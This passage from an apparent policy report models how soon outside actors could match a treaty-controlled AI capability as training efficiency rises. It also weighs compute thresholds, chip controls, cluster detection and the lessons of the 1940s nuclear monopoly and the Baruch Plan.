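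t = ln(4,950) / ln(3) = 8.51 / 1.10 ≈ 7.7 years.

A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Under one proposal in Aguirre's *How to Catch a GPU*, licensing or monitoring would begin only at about this size. Such a cluster performs 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which leaves a 79-fold gap that would take 4.0 years to close at r = 3.

The table gives t in years for these and two larger clusters.

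| Outsiders' hardware | FLOP a year | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns from r = 3 to r = 20 cover the low, middle and high values from today's open field, and r = 60 is Scher's headline estimate. The r = 2 column better fits a treaty under which outsiders must invent their own methods.

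A non-member state with 100,000 H100s and the methods that the authority used can complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months, without any efficiency gain. The treaty can delay such a state only by keeping chips from it or stopping the run.

A law-abiding developer with plenty of monitored chips could train right at MAGIC's limit and would need a little over six years at r = 3. The hidden cluster of 16 chips would take longer.

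Outsiders could also combine small clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training may let several modest groups of chips carry out one large run. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s have about as much compute as the thousand-chip outsider, although slow connections between them would waste some of it. Under the MIRI draft, chips networked to work together count as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

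### Which number matters most

Large errors in the size of the gap move the date only moderately, because the date depends on the gap's logarithm. If outsiders have ten times as many chips as the authority thinks, the date comes ln(10)/ln(r) years earlier, or 2.1 years at r = 3 and about nine months at r = 20. The shift is the same if the capability took the authority 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27.

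An error in r matters most for small outsiders and hardly at all for a state with 100,000 H100s. Raising r from 3 to 20 shortens the 16-chip cluster's wait by 4.9 years, and lowering it to 2 lengthens the wait by about four and a half. For the thousand-chip outsider, lowering r from 3 to 2 adds 2.3 years, slightly more than the authority would gain by finding and seizing nine tenths of the outsider's chips.

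Growth in hardware has the same effect as growth in efficiency, because the formula multiplies g by r. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew by 1.4x a year. An outsider that started with 16 H100s and kept upgrading its chips to match that growth would wait 5.9 years at r = 3 instead of 7.7. Quadrupling its hardware every year would cut the wait to 3.4 years. Chip controls that only slow hardware growth are still useful, but the dates in the table hold only if the controls stop it.

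### When the weights are already outside

If outsiders steal or download a model that already has the capability, neither r nor g matters. The monopoly on that capability ends the day they get the weights, provided they can run them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, according to Scher and colleagues, so a model the size of today's top open-weight ones, about 1,000 GB, would just fit. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP might be larger and need a few more chips, but far fewer than were needed to train it.

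An open-weight model that falls short of the dangerous capability would still reduce the training outsiders need to reach it. Suppose the public model is only as far from that capability as DeepSeek-V3 was from its successor V3.2, which took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP of further training. That figure then replaces 10^27 in the formula. A thousand H100s could do this training in 26 days. Sixteen would need four and a half years with today's methods, but if the compute required falls threefold each year (r = 3), they could do it in one year after a wait of 1.4 years.

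To prevent this, the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model that predates the agreement. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to reach that limit, and nobody would be monitoring them. None of the other three proposals with specific limits in *How to Catch a GPU* gives a figure for post-training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people still disagree about whether a threshold should count post-training and inference at all.

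Whether a usable copy exists therefore matters more than any number in the formula. Without one, r matters most for small outsiders and hardware matters most for large ones.

### Keeping the lead while losing the capability

Outsiders who reach the original capability may still be behind the authority, because it may have advanced in the meantime. Better methods let small developers reach old capabilities (the access effect) and let the largest developer reach new ones (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described both effects for AI systems that learn as much from less data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to compute.

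The next table quantifies the two effects for the thousand-chip outsider at r = 3. The authority repeats its 10^27 FLOP run with the latest methods, which outsiders also have. The last two columns show how much compute the same models would have taken with year-0 methods.

| Year | FLOP needed for the original capability | Outsiders' best, at year-0 efficiency | Authority's best, at year-0 efficiency |
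|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^28 |

The fall in the second column shows the access effect. In year 4, the compute required for the capability drops below what outsiders can use in a year, and the authority loses its monopoly on that capability. The rise in the last two columns shows the performance effect. The authority's newest model in year 4 is worth about 79 times as much compute as the outsiders' best, as it was at the start, and outsiders will need another four years to match it.

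A four-year lead might be enough for Forethought's project, but MAGIC would have failed if the capability outsiders had matched by then was dangerous enough. Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Deepfakes would be much less disruptive if each one took thousands of hours of footage to make, but one system could already make them with as few as 32 video frames. That ability remains even if someone else has a better video model, though the better model may help people detect the fakes.

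The authority could stay ahead longer than the table suggests by increasing its compute each year or keeping its methods secret. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest investors have historically widened their lead by doing both.

### What a pause does to the lead

During a pause, the authority no longer benefits from the performance effect. If the pause begins in year 0, the last column of the table stays at 10^27, and the thousand-chip outsider can start a matching run after four years. An outsider with 10,000 H100s can start after 1.9 years at r = 3, or after about eight months at r = 20.

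Advancing for longer before the pause wouldn't necessarily delay the point at which outsiders catch up with the paused authority. If outsiders learn each new method as soon as the authority does, their best models improve along with the authority's. If the pause began in year 4, the thousand-chip outsider would still need four years to catch up. The authority can pause for longer without being matched only if it has enlarged its training runs before the pause or kept some methods to itself.

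But r may also fall during a pause, since the authority is no longer making discoveries for outsiders to pick up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two rival countries. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = a + δ × G.

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month because knowledge spreads from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less left to learn from the leader and the second part fades. If the gap at the start is G0 and both a and δ are constant, the follower catches up after

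ln(1 + δ × G0 / a) / δ months.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge, and needs 12 months to catch up. If secrecy kept the follower from learning anything more from the leader after the halt, Gan's equations imply that it would need almost two and a half years, assuming constant research speeds.

Hardware growth, by contrast, shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan also considers a pause agreed to by both countries, with each country's installed compute still doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because it has more chips to close the same capability gap. The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to detect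 a violation and respond, unless the treaty also limits chip production.

Slowing capability research may preserve the lead better than stopping it. In Gan's example, a leader that devotes about 0.9% of its compute to capability research stays ahead indefinitely, whereas one that devotes 0.5% to capability research and a quarter to safety loses its lead after about 20 months. MAGIC could not slow down in this way without proof that even slow progress was safe.

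Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the calibration illustrative. The follower in that scenario is a major power close behind the leader, while a small outsider would start much further back and do its own research more slowly. The equations are stronger evidence that leaks and chip growth matter during a pause than they are for any specific estimate of how many months a pause could last.

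### Where the estimate could be wrong

The table of dates assumes that r stays constant for up to twelve years. The 16-chip cluster can succeed only if the compute requirement falls about 5,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a larger fall for language models, 22,000-fold, but it took 11 years of open research with growing budgets. If the authority shared nothing and research restrictions held, r = 2 would be a more natural starting point, and outsiders with up to a thousand H100s would then need about six to twelve years.

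Progress also comes in jumps. If the MIT estimate for the Transformer is right, one comparable invention would close almost the entire gap for the thousand-chip outsider. The historical average already includes the Transformer, so adding another such jump to every forecast would be double-counting. But the outsider could catch up years earlier than forecast if such an invention came soon after the treaty took effect, or years later if none came.

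Outsiders need more than chips and good methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are difficult to engineer, and that an actor who holds most of the high-quality data could have an advantage that efficiency gains don't remove. The formula also assumes that outsiders spend a whole year's compute on one successful run. If only a tenth of their compute went into the final run, as was reportedly the case at OpenAI in 2024, U would be a tenth as large, adding 2.1 years at r = 3. The state with 100,000 H100s would then take as long as the formula gives for the one with 10,000.

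Outsiders could match the monopoly sooner, and with a smaller training run, by using more compute for inference. A model that falls short of the capability might reach it by working longer on each problem. *The Closing Window* treats this as a possible threat to training thresholds, but adds that dangerous results might require so much inference that only large, monitored clusters could produce them.

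The most basic uncertainty is how much compute the capability takes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes training compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be risky, because more compute tends to bring more capability. The formula relies on a much stronger link between the two. Pilz and colleagues note that a model's measured error falls smoothly as compute increases, while practical abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, can appear suddenly. Models trained with equal compute also differ widely. At r = 3, the 41-fold range that Mertens and colleagues found within one company would move the date by 3.4 years, almost as long as the thousand-chip outsider's entire wait.

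## Lowering the compute threshold as efficiency improves

A treaty can offset efficiency gains by repeatedly lowering the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, lowering the threshold at the same rate keeps law-abiding outsiders at the same capability. But each cut brings smaller clusters and more owners under the rules, until the rules cover computers that no authority could monitor.

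### What a falling threshold demands

A threshold that starts at T0 must stand at

T0 / r^t

after t years. The fall from Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP to MAGIC's 10^24 would take 6.3 years at r = 3, 2.3 years at r = 20 and 1.7 years at r = 60. If secrecy and research bans held r to 2, it would take ten years. The fall might also slow down as it went on, because some methods save less on small training runs than on large ones.

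A schedule like this can't correct a starting threshold that is too high. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP when states sign the treaty, a threshold of 10^27 FLOP already permits it. The threshold and the compute required then fall at the same rate, so the threshold stays ten times too high.

To enforce a threshold, officials have to know about every cluster that could complete a forbidden run in a reasonable time. The table sets that time at one year and assumes, as before, that an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025. The last column shows when, under their plan, officials would have registered all clusters of that size.

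| Threshold (FLOP) | Years to reach it at r = 3 | At r = 20 | At r = 60 | Smallest cluster that could do the run in a year | Price of the chips | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79,000 H100s | $2.5 billion | Day 1 |
| 10^26 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7,900 H100s | $250 million | Day 10 |
| 10^25 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 790 H100s | $25 million | Day 100 |
| 10^24 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 79 H100s | $2.5 million | Year 2 |
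| 10^23 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 8 H100s | $250,000 | Exempt |
| 10^22 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1 H100 | $31,000 | Exempt |

Few organisations can spend $2.5 billion on a cluster, but many universities and medium-sized companies could spend $2.5 million. Scher and colleagues fit a curve to data on AI supercomputers to estimate the sizes of the world's AI clusters, and conclude that a few large facilities hold most of the chips while most clusters are small. The later cuts to the threshold would therefore require officials to monitor many more owners but relatively little additional hardware.

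Small clusters are also harder to find. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site with 10,000 chips, since each H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, officials would depend more on sales records, informants and undercover purchases. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

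The compute requirement would keep falling during the search for clusters. Scher and colleagues allow two years for finding the smallest covered clusters, and in that time the requirement would fall ninefold at r = 3 and 400-fold at r = 20. An authority that waited until the threshold reached 10^24 before looking for clusters of 79 chips would therefore start years too late. Scher and colleagues' timetable is also untested, and it assumes that governments have already tracked their larger clusters before the agreement takes effect.

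### The MIRI agreement's limits

The MIRI agreement has the most detailed set of limits in any of these proposals:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and may be monitored.
- Nobody may spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that predates the agreement.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.

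Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they didn't expect models trained at that limit with mid-2025 methods to be dangerous, and because it left some room for progress. That room was small. At r = 3, a run at the limit in October 2026 would match a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP with December 2024 methods, roughly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. The limit may therefore need to be lowered before anyone signs the agreement.

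The 10^22 figure is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The separate limit on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from using these models, but they hope the limit would prevent large modifications.

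The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could find. A cluster that small can't do much forbidden training at first. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 50% utilization and low-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. At the slower speed assumed in the table above, the same run would take five years.

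This protection wouldn't last long if efficiency kept rising. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of r each year. At r = 3, it would be low enough for 16 H100s to reach in a year after about 18 months at the slower speed, or less than eight months at the faster speed. At r = 20, this would take about six months even at the slower speed. An owner could then exceed the threshold on hardware that nobody inspects. The protection would last longer only if the accompanying research ban greatly reduced r.

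Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 chips is already twice what the book considers clearly safe. But halving the limit gains only the time it takes for the compute requirement to halve, which is 7.6 months at r = 3 and less than three months at r = 20. Officials would also have to find and register all the clusters of nine to 16 chips.

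### Detecting progress and changing the numbers

Officials could use the mid-sized runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, to measure r. Before such a run, a developer would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could then ask for copies of the model during and after training and test what it can do.

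Officials could compare models from different years, as researchers do now, but they would know the training compute rather than guess it. According to Scher and colleagues, the technical body would also track new ways of getting better results from old models, such as better prompts, which training records would not reveal.

These tests would be good at detecting widespread progress, such as gains from better data, but much worse at detecting a secret invention, because a developer with an illegal method would have a strong incentive to keep it out of inspected runs. Tests on mid-sized models could also miss improvements that only help much larger ones.

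Once officials detect progress, someone has to lower the threshold. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can change the numbers immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If r stayed at 3, the two governments would have to agree on another threefold cut every year. Whenever they failed to agree, the threshold would stay the same while training became more efficient.

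The If Anyone Builds It draft has a council of 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. If the council couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority would decide. Majority voting would make cuts to the threshold easier to pass, but the United States and China could both be outvoted and might refuse to join for that reason. A treaty could instead schedule the cuts in advance and require a vote to skip one, though none of the drafts does this.

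*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes an initial ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21, with member states reviewing the ban at least once a year. A yearly review is probably frequent enough at r = 3 if the threshold starts with at least a threefold margin. At r = 20, the threshold would need a twentyfold margin to last until the next review.

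### Aguirre's and Forethought's higher limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes an adjustable limit on training compute in the appendices to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, published with *Compute accounting technical details*. He would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require developers in the United States to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety, for instance with mathematical proofs.

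Aguirre counts compute more broadly than Scher and colleagues do. A distilled model's compute total includes the compute used to train the larger model that supplied its examples, so nobody could lawfully train a small model on the outputs of a forbidden one. This would close an important loophole if developers report honestly. But an inspector who looked only at the chips would see a small training run, and would need other evidence of where the examples came from.

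His plan also limits how fast an AI system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s, so the limit would affect only the very largest systems. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. This would let the agency enforce a lower threshold without sending inspectors to every site, but it works only on chips that have the control mechanism.

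Forethought would start at the same level but let the monopoly project decide on changes. That could make cuts quicker, since the project would see the newest methods first. It would also let the project restrict its potential competitors, and outsiders might suspect that motive behind every cut. Under Aguirre's plan, the agency would set the limits after discussion with the signatories, and nobody would be exempt.

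Starting at 10^27 instead of 10^24 postpones the most intrusive enforcement by more than six years at r = 3. It also lets outsiders use a thousand times as much compute to train models in the meantime. The higher limit is acceptable only if models trained below it have no dangerous capabilities, and nobody can currently establish that before training them. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for this reason.

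### Where lowering the threshold stops working

A lower threshold has no effect on chips that officials can't find. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but they gave no source for the estimate. Even 100,000 chips would fill 6,250 clusters of 16. But these chips evaded American export controls, and many may be in data centres that the Chinese government knows about. If China joined the treaty and cooperated, its officials could register those chips. If China stayed out, the chips would add to the computing power of the strongest country outside the treaty.

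*The Closing Window* explains that smuggled chips often leave no formal records, so investigators can't follow them through sales or bank data, but it gives no newer count. It adds that legal sales are quickly increasing the number of AI chips in smaller countries. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres. This is only partly reassuring, because a threshold depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, and a tiny share of a huge stock can be enough for one forbidden run.

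Outsiders might also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. They thought governments determined to cheat could easily afford the split even if it made training 30% more expensive. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts in 2023, so power use alone wouldn't reveal it. Large companies and small groups were still publishing research on distributed training in 2026.

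To make this harder, the MIRI draft limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the size limit again, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the sites. *The Closing Window* warns that skilled adversaries might avoid detection by internet providers. Lowering the limit would also mean inspecting more owners, and people could still use even smaller clusters.

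No training threshold, however low, restricts longer inference. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict it, but lowering that limit enough to stop small groups would also shut down ordinary AI services. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors can control a model's use only if they know about every running copy. They think the best chance of that is to keep the weights inside a few secure data centres, which is impossible once a developer has published them.

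Even without smuggling or distributed training, the threshold would eventually fall to a level that consumer computers could reach. Suppose a gaming graphics card has a tenth of an H100's speed. A threshold that started at 10^27 FLOP would take 12.4 years at r = 3, or 4.5 years at r = 20, to fall to the amount of computation one card can do in a year. If the cards also became 1.3 times faster each year, the rate that Scher and Thiergart cite for computing power per dollar, this would take about ten years at r = 3. A threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP would take about six years at r = 3, even if the cards didn't improve.

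To monitor such computers, an authority would have to inspect what millions of people do at home to catch a few of them. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong and perhaps impossible. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about detecting large networks of home computers, because an effort to pool thousands of machines would probably attract informants or intelligence agencies. If a single card could train a dangerous model, nobody would need to pool machines, and that warning would be lost. *The Closing Window* gives this as an example of the point where control through compute would probably become infeasible.

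The paper also rates how far governments could reverse each loss:

| Loss | Rating in *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|
| Chip owners learn to deceive monitoring devices | Reversible |
| Officials can't trace existing chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Officials can't track new chip production | Difficult to reverse |
| Developers can train dangerous models across many small sites | Difficult to reverse |
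| Training becomes steadily more efficient | Almost impossible to reverse |
| New kinds of AI or longer inference make training limits ineffective | Almost impossible to reverse |

These ratings are judgements, but the pattern makes sense because a government with enough time and political support can collect chips or improve its monitoring devices, but can't make researchers everywhere forget a better method. The paper adds that chips might become effectively unrecoverable if they spread widely enough, and that governments probably wouldn't recognise the point of no return until they had passed it. It therefore recommends that governments track chips now, even if they don't yet want to restrict AI.

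### Controlling the supply of chips

A treaty could restrict how much hardware outsiders have instead of relying mainly on lower thresholds. Under the MIRI agreement, officials would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

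Equipment for making chips would face stricter rules, and even a sale to another member would need the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is usually useful for only a few years, whereas a country that leaves the treaty can keep getting chips from a factory for much longer.

Production is easier to monitor than ownership because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. According to *The Closing Window*, new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. The paper also notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and suggests that governments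 limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead.

These controls wouldn't be enough to replace a falling threshold. An authority relying on hardware alone would have to shrink outsiders' stock of chips by a factor of r each year to hold their capability fixed. At r = 3, that means removing two thirds of their remaining chips every year, and at r = 20, 95%. Chip failures would help a little. If half of outsiders' chips failed every four years and they couldn't replace any, their hardware would shrink by about 16% a year. At r = 3, they would then progress as if r were about 2.5.

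Supply controls are still very useful because they stop outsiders from combining better methods with more hardware. They work best early, before the stock of untracked chips grows, and are more effective against a country that has to import chips than one that can make them.

Governments could also leave chips in place but restrict how people use them. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones, which could run existing models but would be inefficient for large-scale training. Research on distributed training could weaken this control, because it is meant to let chips train together over slow connections.

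Mechanisms on chips could also report the chips' location or stop them from working without permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing mechanisms secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years. They hope that technicians could then fit these to existing chips within another year or two, provided that officials already knew where the chips were. Over those three to seven years, at r = 3, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of between 27 and more than 2,000.

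Destroying existing AI chips and closing the factories would be more effective. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its computing capacity, whereas with the chips intact it could switch existing data centres to forbidden training. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose all the chips' safe uses. They were optimistic that inspections and a credible threat of force would be enough.

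### Uses that a low threshold would block

States might not accept a threshold low enough to be safe, because it would prevent them from developing AI they want for their companies, hospitals and armed forces. The MIRI agreement restricts new training but lets people keep running existing models, whereas Miotti's draft also bans possessing or using any system above the threshold. Under Miotti's rule, each cut to the threshold could outlaw models that people had trained legally the year before, and anyone who had downloaded a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would be in violation from the start.

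The usual reply is that the treaty can exempt narrow uses. The MIRI agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, with extra oversight above 10^24 FLOP. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that the best systems for tasks such as recognising speech or making scientific predictions are often narrow and need far less compute than his limit. He thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up more general AI for now, though he admits some medical advances would take longer.

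This is a strong reply for narrow tools. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, so a threshold that started at 10^27 would take almost 15 years to reach a similar system at r = 3, and more than five at r = 20. Long before then, the authority would have much greater trouble with small clusters and home computers. But some specialised biological models could be dangerous themselves, so officials would have to judge what a model can do as well as how specialised it is.

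Exemptions help much less with general-purpose models, which are valuable because they can do many kinds of work. A model that finds and repairs faults in a hospital's software needs many of the skills an attacker would use. States that wanted such models would have to keep using old ones or rely on the treaty authority's services. Those services would be available only under a monopoly, and customers could use the answers they receive for distillation.

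The process for granting exemptions could also cause resentment. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body decides whether a use is safe, but the United States and China can each veto the decision. A country that wanted to train a large medical model would therefore need two of its main competitors not to object. The If Anyone Builds It draft instead requires approval from two thirds of its 15-member council, which gives smaller states more influence but could slow exemptions.

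Exempted projects would use clusters large enough to train other models, so inspectors would have to confirm that each project trained only the model it had described. As the threshold fell, more projects would need exemptions, and more companies and ministries would have a reason to oppose lowering it again. Pressure to stop lowering the threshold would therefore be greatest in the later years, when the authority would also have the most small clusters to find.

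## How two earlier monopolies were lost: nuclear weapons and Intelsat

Two older monopolies allow a rough comparison with these forecasts, which nobody can test on a real AI monopoly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed giving the dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority. Intelsat, the organisation on which Forethought models its AI proposal, had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

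### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test got worse as the date approached. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). By March 1946, when both men and three others signed the letter introducing *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), all five seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought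 mid-1953 the most probable date, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a company's website.

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 but kept its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe report that its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union. An AI treaty authority that lost its monopoly but kept its lead might gain more from that lead than the United States did. More nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding strategic value.

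The Soviet Union caught up through a huge industrial effort of its own, without waiting for bombs to become cheaper to make. Its closest equivalent in AI is therefore the non-member state with 100,000 H100s, for which efficiency gains hardly matter. The four years the American monopoly lasted are a poor guide to how long a small outsider would need.

### What spies contributed, and what the bomb itself revealed

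The first Soviet bomb used a stolen design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, gave the Soviets the method for detonating plutonium. A review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* describes the 1949 test as a trial of Fuchs's recipe.

MiGFlug reports that historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. That is a weak source for an important number, but Holloway similarly thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. They tested their own design in 1951, although by then they had the reactors and experience from the first bomb.

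Barnard and colleagues had tried to estimate in advance how much time a rival would save if it learned America's theoretical secrets. They thought it might save a year or so, or no significant time. The knowledge would let the rival skip unworkable approaches, settle parts of the design earlier, and work on several steps at once, but it would still need a major industrial programme lasting years.

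Even the stolen information took work to use. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he presented it as promising lines of research, which they then investigated independently. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium, which spies couldn't steal in useful amounts.

There seems to be no comparable estimate, in years, of the effect of simply knowing that a bomb was possible. Secrecy was itself a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because articles on nuclear topics had suddenly vanished from their journals. Stalin and his closest colleagues already knew a lot about the American project by the eve of its first test, but Carnegie Corporation of New York notes that they still saw no need to hurry.

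The Soviet project accelerated after the United States used the bomb on Japan. The bombing may have mattered more than any stolen document, but its effect is hard to isolate because the end of the war also freed people and money for the work. An AI authority that demonstrated a decisive new capability could prompt a similar acceleration by a government that had known about it for years and done little.

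The one-to-two-year figure doesn't apply to stolen model weights, because they are the finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions, but it still had to make the plutonium.

### An authority that would own the uranium

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (Barnard et al., 1946) started from the premise that the American monopoly couldn't last, and set out how an international one could replace it.

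The consultants rejected the obvious plan of banning nuclear weapons and sending inspectors to check. Many of the same steps go into making fuel for power stations and explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant's owners intended. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and capable scientists wouldn't want such dreary work. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory whose operating principle they have never heard of.

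The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors and certain power stations under licence. The authority would keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work as the technology changed.

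This arrangement was meant to give other countries time to respond to a violation:

- Any mine or plant outside the authority would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its mere existence would be an unambiguous warning.
- The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that seized those on its territory would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar facilities within their own borders.
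- The authority would keep stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, "denature" them, which meant mixing in substances that made them unsuitable for weapons. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country diverting such fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

Denaturing, the last safeguard, was weaker than the consultants thought. In April 1946, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing led General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, to assemble a group of scientists to assess it. Zaidi and Dafoe state that denaturing in the plan's sense isn't technically possible, which means that part of the promised warning time rested on a technical mistake.

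The rest depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues were confident that nobody could make a bomb without it, and that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and a good one while training a dangerous model takes thousands of them. Once home computers are enough, the authority would face the same difficulty that Barnard and colleagues described for clay and iron.

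The plan also differed from the AI proposals in how it treated knowledge. Barnard and colleagues thought that attempts to suppress scientific curiosity were bound to fail, and expected that there would eventually be no secrets about atomic energy. They could accept this because knowing how to make a bomb was useless without fissile material. An AI authority that published its methods would immediately give outsiders an efficiency gain.

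### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American representative, presented his tougher version of the plan to a new United Nations commission. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original plan as relying on openness and Soviet cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Baruch's version would have added swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and moved mining and refining back towards private industry.

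The order of steps was also a problem for the Soviet Union, because Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process.

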